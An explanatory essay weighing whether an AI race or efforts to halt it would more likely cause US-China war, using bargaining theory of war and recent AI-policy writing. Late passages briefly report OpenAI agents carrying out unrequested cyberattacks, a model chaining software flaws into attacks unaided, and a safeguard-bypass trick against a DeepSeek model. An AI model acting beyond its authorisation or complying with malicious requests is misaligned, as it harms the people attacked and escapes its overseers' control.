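# Would racing for advanced AI or trying to stop it be likelier to cause a great-power war?

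## The question, its terms and why states fight

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may change the balance of power between states, and scholars of war since Thucydides have counted such shifts among its causes. The United States and China matter most here because they lead the world in AI development and both have nuclear weapons. AI could bring them into conflict in two nearly opposite ways. In the first, they race to build the most capable systems, and the one falling behind attacks before its rival becomes too strong to challenge. In the second, a government concludes that nobody should build such systems yet and attacks a project that continues anyway.

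A race for advanced AI may provoke an attack, and so may an attempt to stop it, because a ban means little unless somebody is prepared to act when a developer breaks it. Which danger is larger is partly a question of evidence, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people mean by words like "superintelligence" and "prevention", and in what they think makes states fight.

### The terms

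Great-power conflict covers armed conflict between major powers and cyber or physical attacks large enough to lead to it. A data-centre strike that kills nobody can therefore count if the state that owns the centre might respond with force.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the most competent people as the standard, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. AGI could lead to it quickly if AI systems took over AI research and each generation helped to build the next, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. The speed may matter as much as the endpoint for the risk of war, because states have time to adjust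 when a rival's power grows over decades but not when it grows over months.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Much of the case for racing depends on the idea that AGI would give the winner such an advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that losing the race is far less frightening if it would not.

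It is doubtful that advanced AI would give the leading state a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that the state would have to push the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise make the advantage depend on undermining a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks it more likely than not that a country which alone developed superintelligence would go on to gain a decisive advantage, but a reader who had studied the matter put the probability below 10%. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also describe a lesser advantage, "subnuclear dominance", which is the power to subdue adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. A rival's beliefs about all this may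 matter more than what is technically possible, since governments act on their beliefs.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their makers' wishes and nobody can stop them any longer. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, it harms the state that built the system along with everyone else.

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when a state bombs a data centre because the model it will train next year might upset the balance of power. An attack is pre-emptive if the state thinks its rival is about to strike, for example if a cyberattack on its missile command seems hours away. Writers on AI often blur the two (Delaney, for example, writes "pre-emptive" for attacks that are preventive), but the difference matters in practice because a preventive attacker has time to try something else first.

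### Winning and safety as motives

An action is competition-driven when a government or developer takes it to gain or keep an advantage over a rival. It is safety-driven when its purpose is to prevent a catastrophe from AI, such as loss of control, no matter who builds the system. A government that builds faster only because it fears coming second is still competing.

Both positions appear in public statements. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who wants policies that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". On the other side, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus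 that developers can do it safely.

Actions are harder to sort than statements, because almost any of them can serve either purpose.

| Action | Competition-driven when the aim is to | Safety-driven when the aim is to |
|---|---|---|
| Building faster | reach a decisive lead, or deny it to a rival | put the most careful developer in front |
| Secrecy | surprise a rival or hide a weakness | keep dangerous models from thieves and terrorists |
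| Chip controls | hold back a rival's army and economy | slow the most dangerous development everywhere |
| Sabotage | keep a rival from dominance | stop a project that seems close to loss of control |
| Unilateral pause | secure a lead against theft, or win concessions | wait until control methods are good enough |
| Enforced halt | freeze the ranking while ahead, or before falling further behind | keep anyone from building what nobody can control |

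People most often misread the bottom row, because a halt sounds like a safety measure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries could choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. A state that expects to lose a race has a competitive reason to call it off. Within one government, a defence ministry and a science ministry may also back the same chip controls for different reasons.

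A state can see what its rival does but has to guess why. Chinese officials cannot observe whether the drafters of an American ban on chip sales were worried about runaway AI or about the Chinese navy, and China loses the same number of chips either way. Motive therefore matters mainly because it helps predict what a state would do next, such as whether it would accept the same limits on itself.

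### Cause and trigger

Historians separate the underlying causes of a war from its immediate trigger. In 1914 the trigger was the murder of an Austrian archduke. Fearon (1995) recounts in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that one of the causes was German leaders' fear that Russian military power was growing too fast. On Fearon's reading, that fear did not start the war by itself, but it made them much more willing to risk one.

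The same separation applies to AI. Suppose that one power bans superintelligence, another builds towards it anyway, and a missile strike on the second power's data centres grows into a war. The strike to enforce the ban triggers the war, but the second power's building is also a cause, because without it there would be nothing to strike.

In the case just described, the war might not have happened without both the race and the attempt to stop it. If so, there is no sensible way to divide responsibility between them into shares that add up to 100%. Still, removing the race would also remove the reason for enforcement, whereas removing enforcement would leave the race and the fear of falling behind. But a ban that nobody would enforce may allow the race to start again.

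### From fear to fighting

Why should either situation end in war? One familiar answer is the security dilemma, which Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined as the problem that many of the steps a state takes for its own security make other states less secure. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, so it menaced Germany whatever the British intended. ("Security" here means safety from other states, so arming out of this kind of fear is competition-driven, however defensive it feels.)

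Jervis argued that the security dilemma depends most on how much a state would lose if it held back and its rival did not. A state that could survive a surprise can wait and see. His example is the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. Disagreements about racing for superintelligence are often also about whether coming second is survivable.

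Fearon accepted that the security dilemma may explain arms races but denied that it explains war. War is costly, so two rational states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Let two states divide something worth 1, let state A win a war with probability *p*, and let war cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. If they fight, A can expect *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and B 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. Any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> leaves both better off than war. With even odds and costs of 0.1 each, that range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. An explanation of war between rational states has to show what keeps them from agreeing on a share in that range, and Fearon found two convincing explanations.

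One reason states fight is that they have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 percent if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to more than 100 percent, which left little room for a deal. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan.

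AI seems likely to make this worse. Satellites can count missile silos and even give a fair idea of a data centre's capacity, but Delaney observes that they do not show which algorithms are running inside. Rendall and colleagues add that existing measurements of AI capability are imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments could look at the same buildings and draw opposite conclusions about who is ahead. Spies inside the leading project would narrow the gap between their assessments.

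Fearon's other possible explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. He used this to explain preventive war. In his account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whereas the usual explanation is that it expects the rival to attack it later. In 1914 Russia might have liked to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans. But the promise would have been worthless, because a stronger Russia would have had an incentive to press and Austria-Hungary would have had to give way.

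Neither side in this story has to be greedy or mistaken about the other. The problem therefore differs from ordinary mistrust, and reassurance about a rival's present intentions does not remove the danger. With AI, a state's intentions may also change as it nears dominance, which Patell and Guest call "type shift".

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) turned Fearon's account into a general condition. Peace saves the resources that fighting would destroy, and the two sides can share this surplus. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus. A series of small adjustments can accommodate slow shifts but not large, rapid ones.

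Powell showed that the same condition covers pre-emptive attacks. If striking first improves a state's odds, a state that keeps negotiating gives that advantage to its opponent, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. The condition also bears on the common idea that superintelligence is a prize nobody can share. Two sides could settle who gets an indivisible prize by drawing lots with the same odds as a war, which would spare them the losses of fighting. They can't rely on this because the loser of the draw might not honour the result.

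Powell also warned against expecting information to bring peace. British leaders in the 1930s were deeply unsure what Hitler wanted, and they became more willing to fight as they grew more certain. Delaney argues that more openness about AI capabilities would probably lower the risk of war, but concedes that learning more about a rival's progress might also make a country more alarmed.

### A worked example

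A simple calculation shows how the commitment problem works. States A and B divide a prize worth 100 in each of three periods. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize in every remaining period, and each side loses 10 by fighting. A now has a 50% chance of winning. After the first period, B will acquire advanced AI, and A's chance will drop to 5%.

If A attacks now, it has a 50% chance of winning 300 and loses 10 by fighting, so it can expect 140. B can also expect 140. Together they can expect 280 of the 300 available, so war wastes 20, and both would do better with an even split of 150 each.

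B cannot credibly offer that split. Once B has the advanced AI, a war over the remaining 200 would be worth 0.05 × 200 − 10 = 0 to A, so B can keep everything in periods two and three and A can do no better than accept. The most B can do to prevent an attack is hand over the entire prize in period one. Peace is then worth at most 100 to A, and war is worth 140, so A attacks.

The result would be the same even if B were more generous. In periods two and three B can secure 180 by force, so A could trust it to leave at most 20, which would raise what A gets from peace only to 120. In Powell's terms, the amount B can secure by force grows from 140 to 180, and this shift of 40 is larger than the 20 that peace would save.

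Now suppose the shift happens only with probability *q*. If B's project fails, A's chance of winning stays even, and a later war would be worth 0.5 × 200 − 10 = 90 to A. B would then have to offer A 90, assuming it offers only what A could get by fighting. Peace is therefore worth up to 100 + 90(1 − *q*) to A, which is at least 140 as long as *q* is no more than about 0.56. If B instead left A everything B could not take by force, the limit would be about 0.78.

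So a rival's doubts about a coming shift in power can keep the peace. Patell and Guest list three things that an adversary of the United States might doubt: that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use it to crush others. Each doubt lowers the adversary's estimate of the chance of a ruinous shift. If it gave the first a 70% chance, and each of the others a 70% chance assuming the earlier ones held, it would put the chance of all three at about 34%, well under the limit in the example. Uncertainty about whether the balance of power will shift makes an attack less urgent, whereas uncertainty about who would win a war now, the kind that ruined the bargaining of 1904, makes a deal harder to find. A visible breakthrough, such as clear signs of an intelligence explosion, could therefore be more dangerous than years of rumour.

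Fearon observed that a rising state may have a reason to limit its own new strength, since doing so may prevent an attack. In the example, if B capped its AI so that A kept a 25% chance of winning a later war, peace would again be worth 140 to A, and B would do better than it does by fighting. However, A would have to be able to check the cap.

The losses from war matter even more. If B offers A only its war value, A no longer gains by attacking once its losses from war exceed 50, half of one period's prize. In a war between nuclear powers, losses could far exceed half the value of almost anything at stake, which is a strong reason to expect deterrence to hold. That reason does not apply to a government that believes its own survival is at stake.

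This calculation leaves out much of what could start a real war. It lets A choose only between peace and a decisive war, but real governments can also choose theft, sabotage or a blockade, and can end up in a larger war than they chose. It assumes that an attack would destroy B's lead. It also treats each state as a single rational decision-maker, although private companies build the most advanced American systems. Foreign observers may not distinguish between those companies and the state. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military writers regularly treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as part of American state power. Fearon set aside leaders who are irrational and those who gain from a war while others suffer the harm, though he granted that both matter.

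The example also assumes that the prize keeps its value whoever wins it, which is how a race for advantage looks to those in it. That assumption would fail if B's system were likely to escape B's control, because B would then lose as well. If B saw this, it would have its own reason to stop. A safety-driven attack therefore makes sense only if the two governments disagree about how dangerous the project is, or if they agree that both should stop but cannot trust each other to stay stopped. A disagreement about danger may be even harder to settle than the one between Russia and Japan over their armies, because there are no past superintelligences to learn from. The distrust is a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described, and it would arise even between two governments that had no wish to dominate each other.

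## The case that racing for superintelligence would cause the war

Katzke and Futerman wrote *The Manhattan Trap* in December 2024, as support for an American crash programme was growing in Washington. They applied something close to Fearon's account of preventive war to superintelligence. They assumed, as advocates of racing already do, that superintelligence is possible and would be decisive, and asked what else follows. A reader who rejects those assumptions can reject their conclusion, but must also give up most of the case for racing.

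### The argument from the racers' own premises

Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. That would require a leap in capability too fast for rivals to match with their own projects, and systems that could neutralize a nuclear power's threat of retaliation. This is why Katzke and Futerman write about superintelligence rather than AGI. A state might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from inventing it, and other states would probably have time to do the same.

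Advocates of an American superintelligence project also assume that governments understand the stakes and put their own survival first. They need this assumption because they usually argue that China will otherwise build superintelligence before the United States does.

If both assumptions hold, each government has to see the other's project as a threat to its survival. Nuclear powers deter each other because each could strike back after a surprise attack. In a 1990 joint statement, the United States and the Soviet Union favoured weapons that could survive a first strike, so that neither side would be tempted to launch one. Chinese strategists also link stability to mutual vulnerability. A government that expected an American AI project to neutralise its deterrent would have a strong reason to destroy the project before it was finished.

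Such a government would have to reckon with American retaliation, and an all-out nuclear war would be about as bad for it as losing the race. But it could try something smaller, such as a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip plants. It might bet that the United States would not start a nuclear war over a limited attack. Katzke and Futerman think these lesser options make an attack more likely, because they seem less likely to bring full-scale retaliation. (They call such an attack "preemptive", though it is preventive.)

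In this scenario, one state builds superintelligence to get ahead and the other attacks to avoid subjugation. Both are acting because of competition, not to make AI safe.

The weak point in the argument is its timing. The leader's advantage has to arrive too suddenly for rivals to match it, but with enough warning for them to attack. Both can be true if governments see the danger years before the decisive advance. But then they also have years to negotiate, spy or build, and little reason to risk a war early on. The argument therefore works best for the last stage of a race, when the rival no longer expects to catch up and the leader has not yet finished.

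### When a state could race without provoking an attack

Katzke and Futerman allow that a state could race without much risk of war if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, if it could keep its progress secret, or if its rivals expected to win.

The United States might race against a China that does not understand the stakes and is not racing, either because it misreads China or because it wants to build early in case China starts later. The argument that the United States has no need to race an unaware China leaves out these possibilities. China's unawareness would keep the peace for a while, but an American national project large enough to win would itself show Chinese leaders that superintelligence matters. They would learn this late, when the American lead was already large and little time was left for anything except force.

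Secrecy looks no more dependable. Construction, energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would all help reveal a large project, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Tight security would also concentrate the work in fewer places, where a single attack could do more damage. Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma: if spies can get into the project, the rival can steal the results and keep up, but if they can't, the rival may turn to force.

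However, a state can hide its progress more easily than the project itself. A rival that can see the buildings may still not know that the AI systems inside have begun to speed up their own development. This secrecy might let the state get past the most dangerous stage before anyone reacted. It might also lead a rival with little information to assume the worst and attack a project that is nowhere near success.

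The remaining case is a rival that expects to win. Suppose China thinks a limited attack would leave it about as well off as a 30% chance of winning the race. It will hold back only while it thinks its chance of winning is at least 30%. To avoid an attack, the United States would therefore have to accept a race close enough for China to think it has a serious chance, which would leave little time for caution.

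Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* made a widely read case for racing, hoped to avoid this. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead and then "cash in" parts of it for safety work, as Rendall and colleagues quote him. But the lead that allowed this safety work would also tempt China to attack. Chinese overconfidence would reduce that temptation, since a government that wrongly thinks it is winning has no reason to strike. Overconfidence made a deal harder to find in 1904, but in an AI race it could postpone an attack until China realized it was behind.

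### Being overtaken, going to war and losing control

Rendall and colleagues organise their case around three dangers of a race: the United States could be overtaken, it could provoke a war, or humanity could lose control of the AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races and the last is new. Measures against one danger can worsen another. A long lead protects a state from being overtaken but gives its rival more reason to attack. The rival has less reason to attack when the race is close, but then either side may lose the race and both have less time for safety.

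Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a rational government might enter such a race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If they think a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control of their own, building one looks safer.

That comparison leaves out war. Suppose the project might also provoke a ruinous war before it is complete, and that American leaders consider such a war equally bad. If the chance of war is *w*, the total chance of disaster from building is *w* + 0.1(1 − *w*), which passes 20% once *w* exceeds about 11%. With these numbers, a fairly modest risk of war would reverse the decision. A government that considers the risks from China and runaway AI but not the risk of war will be too willing to race.

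Better methods of controlling AI would not remove the risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* that a preventive war could start even if the AI were aligned, meaning that it pursued the goals its makers intended. China might have more to fear from a superintelligence that reliably obeyed Washington than from one that nobody could use. Technical safety research could therefore reduce a rival's fear of unsafe AI but give it more reason to attack to avoid losing the race. An agreement that gave the likely loser less reason to fight would help, but governments need time to negotiate one, and a race takes that time away.

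The two authors think that racing and threats to sabotage AI projects both raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but they say they cannot determine which raises it more.

A race could also lead to war without anyone planning a preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a nuclear power that was falling behind might hand launch decisions to machines to make sure it could still retaliate. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. They also worry that a state could enter a crisis unaware that hackers had already compromised its forces, in which case both sides might expect to win.

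### Whether speed is itself the danger

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume of essays from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes opposing views on the speed of AGI development. Political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks a long and murky approach to AGI is more dangerous than a quick one. AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks haste is what makes a crisis likely.

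Brundage argues that a state might attack because it expected a rival's AI to make its defences obsolete or to open a huge gap in economic growth. His argument does not depend on superintelligence or complete dominance. He thinks the usual reasons for expecting restraint are weaker with AI because the strategic position could change within weeks or months, whereas Cold War governments had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to build communication channels between their armed forces.

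Some of these fears would be more dangerous than others. Under Powell's condition, rivals could still reach a settlement if a gap in growth opened over years, but they might not be able to if one of them suddenly lost its nuclear deterrent. Brundage's argument is therefore strongest where it depends on sudden changes.

He also describes a "flash war", by analogy with the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010. Automated systems on each side would respond to one another so quickly that fighting would escalate before human leaders understood what was happening. This could happen between any armed forces that rely heavily on automation, even without a race for superintelligence, but fierce competition makes them more likely to adopt such systems before anyone has prepared for an accident.

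Brundage's evidence that competition leads to carelessness comes from companies. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did so. In 2023 companies had sometimes held models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they were reporting outside testing that lasted days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better testing procedures explain part of this change. The evidence also concerns companies rushing chatbots to market rather than governments rushing into war, so it bears more directly on accidents and loss of control than on preventive attack.

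### Which acts carry the danger

The most dangerous acts in a race are those that remove a rival's doubts about whether a ruinous shift in power is coming.

A government crash programme would suggest to rivals both that a decisive advantage is possible and that the United States is on course to get one. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Such a programme would show that the government itself wanted AGI enough to pay for it. The name would also remind foreign governments that the original project produced a weapon, which the United States used within weeks of testing it.

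American policy has not consistently matched that call. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they did not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also noted that Washington had conditionally allowed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a highly capable AI chip. A government fully committed to racing would probably not allow those sales.

Automating AI research in secret is also dangerous because AI systems that take over the work of improving AI could turn a small lead into a large one before rivals can respond. Rendall and colleagues think a rival would be especially likely to risk war if it saw clear signs of this, and they suggest that AI coding agents may already have started the process. Secrecy would delay rivals' alarm, but a leak could then shock them by revealing months of progress at once. A company could automate its research for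 commercial reasons, without any government order, and leave its government to handle the crisis.

Rivals may also doubt what the winner would do, and declared aims of dominance bear on that doubt. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Amodei also spoke of an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Officials in Beijing or Moscow might understandably take that as a threat to their governments, even if Amodei meant to protect democracy.

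The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 likewise opens by describing a race for "global dominance", but the phrase may mean less than it seems to. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, several of the administration's officials did not believe that AGI was near. David Sacks, its leading AI adviser at the time, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology and not China's, which is closer to a trade policy than a plan for conquest. Foreign readers could not be expected to know this. At a meeting in Shanghai just after the plan came out, a Chinese participant said its first line had made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

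### How companies shaped the race story

AI developers have done much to spread the belief that a race is under way. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines their role. The Transformer article, written by one of those co-authors, draws heavily on that work. It cites a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said the company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. An official eventually decided that this was a sales pitch.

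Companies have since used China to argue against regulation and for public money. In 2018 Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful AI models, claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in a request for looser copyright rules on training data.

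In January 2025 Alexandr Wang told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". At the time Wang headed Scale AI, a data company that had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Later in 2025 he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that a race could end in disaster.

Anthropic and Nvidia both appeal to the contest with China but disagree about how to win it. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage.

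None of this shows that the warnings were insincere, and commercial interest was not the only force behind them. Transformer's account of the Biden administration's chip controls includes officials and advisers from circles concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the idea spread in Washington that AGI might come soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. People who feared AI helped to popularise the premise on which the case for racing depends. (Transformer discloses that its own main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, financed some of the organisations involved.)

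China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. The government also has not pooled China's computing power into one national effort, which a serious state project would probably require. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI, but their companies invest far less than their American competitors.

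On the public evidence, the race to superintelligence is so far mostly an American idea. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view and warn that China may feel compelled to join the race if the idea takes hold. Published plans cannot rule out a secret programme, however, because a government that had one might well write cautious documents.

*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats talk of a race as a risk separate from an actual race. Such talk can make war more likely by encouraging the United States to build faster and by giving China reasons to think that the United States is seeking dominance. The second effect does not depend on the first, so a lobbyist who invokes a race only to get a tax break or a weaker safety law could still add to Chinese fears.

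### If a decisive advantage is impossible

The argument for preventive war assumes a decisive advantage that may never exist. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest in *Against racing to AGI* that no single step in AI capability may be decisive. If AI advanced through 30 levels, a state at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. To dominate, a state would need a long lead, which is hard to keep when rivals can steal models or sabotage projects. AI companies generally rank at two or three on a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, and stopping the most determined states takes a five. An intelligence explosion could open a long lead, but it would also make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, and then no state would hold the advantage.

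Fearon, whose theory of war underlies much of this debate, goes further in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that AGI would not give a state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared nuclear power's weapons or a perfect defence against them. An attacker could not test its plan in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect key systems from outside networks. Even a state with an enormous lead in wealth and conventional forces could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

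If Fearon is right, the race offers no prize worth a war, but leaders who believe otherwise could still start one. Karl Mueller, another contributor to that volume, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. A government might attack because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible, and it would have little chance to check whether the fear was justified. Rendall and colleagues compare humans speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

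Mueller is right that belief can be enough, but the belief would have to be strong. In the previous section's example, state A attacked only if it put the chance of a ruinous shift in power above about 56%, and the much larger losses of a nuclear war would raise that threshold. A vague worry that superintelligence might be decisive would fall far short of it. But the racers could strengthen the belief. If the United States spent on the scale of a wartime project while its leading developers promised military superiority, foreign analysts might reasonably suspect that the people closest to the technology knew something that the analysts did not.

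The belief now seems more common in the United States than in China, although American officials are divided about it. *The Manhattan Trap* presents China as the likely attacker because it is written for Americans who want to race. Chinese leaders who think of AI as something like electricity might watch an American project for years without much alarm, while American leaders who had long heard that second place meant subjugation could be much more alarmed by a sudden Chinese lead. If the belief drives preventive attacks, the United States may be at least as likely as China to launch one.

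## The case that a lead keeps the peace

*The Manhattan Trap* describes a war started by a desperate state that is losing the race. Many supporters of an American lead instead expect aggression to come from an authoritarian state that has pulled ahead. They think the United States prevents war by staying ahead, and that a one-sided pause would invite it.

### Why falling behind might invite aggression

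In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch distinguish definite races, which have a finish line and a permanent winner, from indefinite ones, in which it matters who is ahead at each moment. The Anglo-German naval race before 1914 was indefinite, because either side could always build more ships. They think the AI race is indefinite too, so even a brief Chinese advantage would be dangerous. If Chinese leaders drew level with the United States but did not expect to stay level, they might move against Taiwan while they could. Prasad and Welch call this pressure "temporal claustrophobia", a phrase they take from the historian Nick Mulder.

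Aschenbrenner gave the argument much of its present form in 2024. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's superiority over Iraq in 1991, and he hoped to use part of that lead for safety work. He called hopes for an early safety treaty with China "fanciful", because a government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see that military dominance was at stake. He therefore wanted the United States to secure its lead first and then offer a deal, under which it would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively, and other countries would give up their own projects.

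That promise faces Fearon's commitment problem. Aschenbrenner doubted that a treaty could hold while both sides might still win by cheating, but under his own deal only one side could win that way.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is a fuller and more recent statement of the lead view. Anthropic hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months in the most capable models and warns against a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race". It argues that new abilities could reach armed forces within weeks, so a lead in models would quickly become a lead in weapons. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of April 2026 that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure.

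Anthropic also expects a lead to make AI safer, because companies with a rival close behind release products sooner and test them less. It reports that only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. American government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards and found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The company also thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

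However, the haste Brundage documented in 2025 was among American companies competing with one another. A longer lead over China gives these companies time for safety work only if they agree to use it that way.

### A conflict over the world order

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, base the argument on a harsher premise, that the United States and China want incompatible world orders and the technology race follows from that conflict. They draw on the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that arms races are about politics. On this view, China's designs on Taiwan come from its political goals and AI affects only its power to carry them out, so a treaty on AI would not change the underlying conflict.

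A treaty would also weaken the side that complied with it. Dodge and Hochberg think China favours AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. They cite the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control and Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other powers knew about but did not punish. American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. Inspectors would also have few distinct weapons to count, because the same model can write a legal brief and plan a phishing campaign.

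They conclude that the United States should deny its rivals chips and other inputs and go as fast as possible, to keep "technical overmatch and escalation dominance". Escalation dominance is the ability to win at every level of fighting, so that a rival gains nothing by escalating. This is the lead view's best answer to the concern in *The Manhattan Trap* about limited strikes on data centres, because a limited strike is much less tempting against an opponent who can win whatever fighting follows.

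The answer works only once the United States has that dominance. Dodge and Hochberg write that states value some interests enough to risk war for them. A Chinese government with such interests would have most reason to fight before American dominance was complete, and Dodge and Hochberg do not explain how the United States would get through that period safely. They also treat Chinese aims as fixed. The Pentagon's 2026 National Defense Strategy claims that China could accept a "decent peace" on terms favourable to Americans. They dismiss this claim as baseless, but their evidence is mostly about Chinese cheating and military plans, and a frightened state might also cheat and make such plans.

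### Slowing down while staying ahead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) tried to combine the case for a lead with a slowdown. Puel (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had still thought slowing down impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Amodei changed his mind because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, progress had sped up sharply since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

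The plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with employee-like access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek coordination with authoritarian states. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that in the second step, American companies could slow only by as much as they lead projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. In a passage quoted there, Amodei argues that if American companies slowed more, those projects would run the risks of losing control that they are trying to prevent. If the projects avoided those risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

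Amodei (2026) kept this position in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He supported talks with China alongside continued export controls, and insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, but in May Anthropic estimated the American lead at "at least several months". A lead of several months is too short for a year's delay. The plan therefore needs either a longer lead, which tighter chip controls are meant to provide, or a slowdown in China too. Any part of the lead spent on safety also no longer deters anyone. If American companies used up their whole lead, they would end up in the neck-and-neck race that Anthropic wants to avoid.

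One reply is that a slowdown by the leader would also slow its followers. The newsletter essay *America First* speculates that a coordinated slowdown in the United States would hold back open models elsewhere, because their makers learn from American ones. Suppose the lead is six months and a third of Chinese progress depends on new American models. China would then gain only four months during a six-month pause, and would need nine months to close the gap. But nobody knows the real share. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, does not fully explain Chinese progress, and that Chinese laboratories also make genuine innovations.

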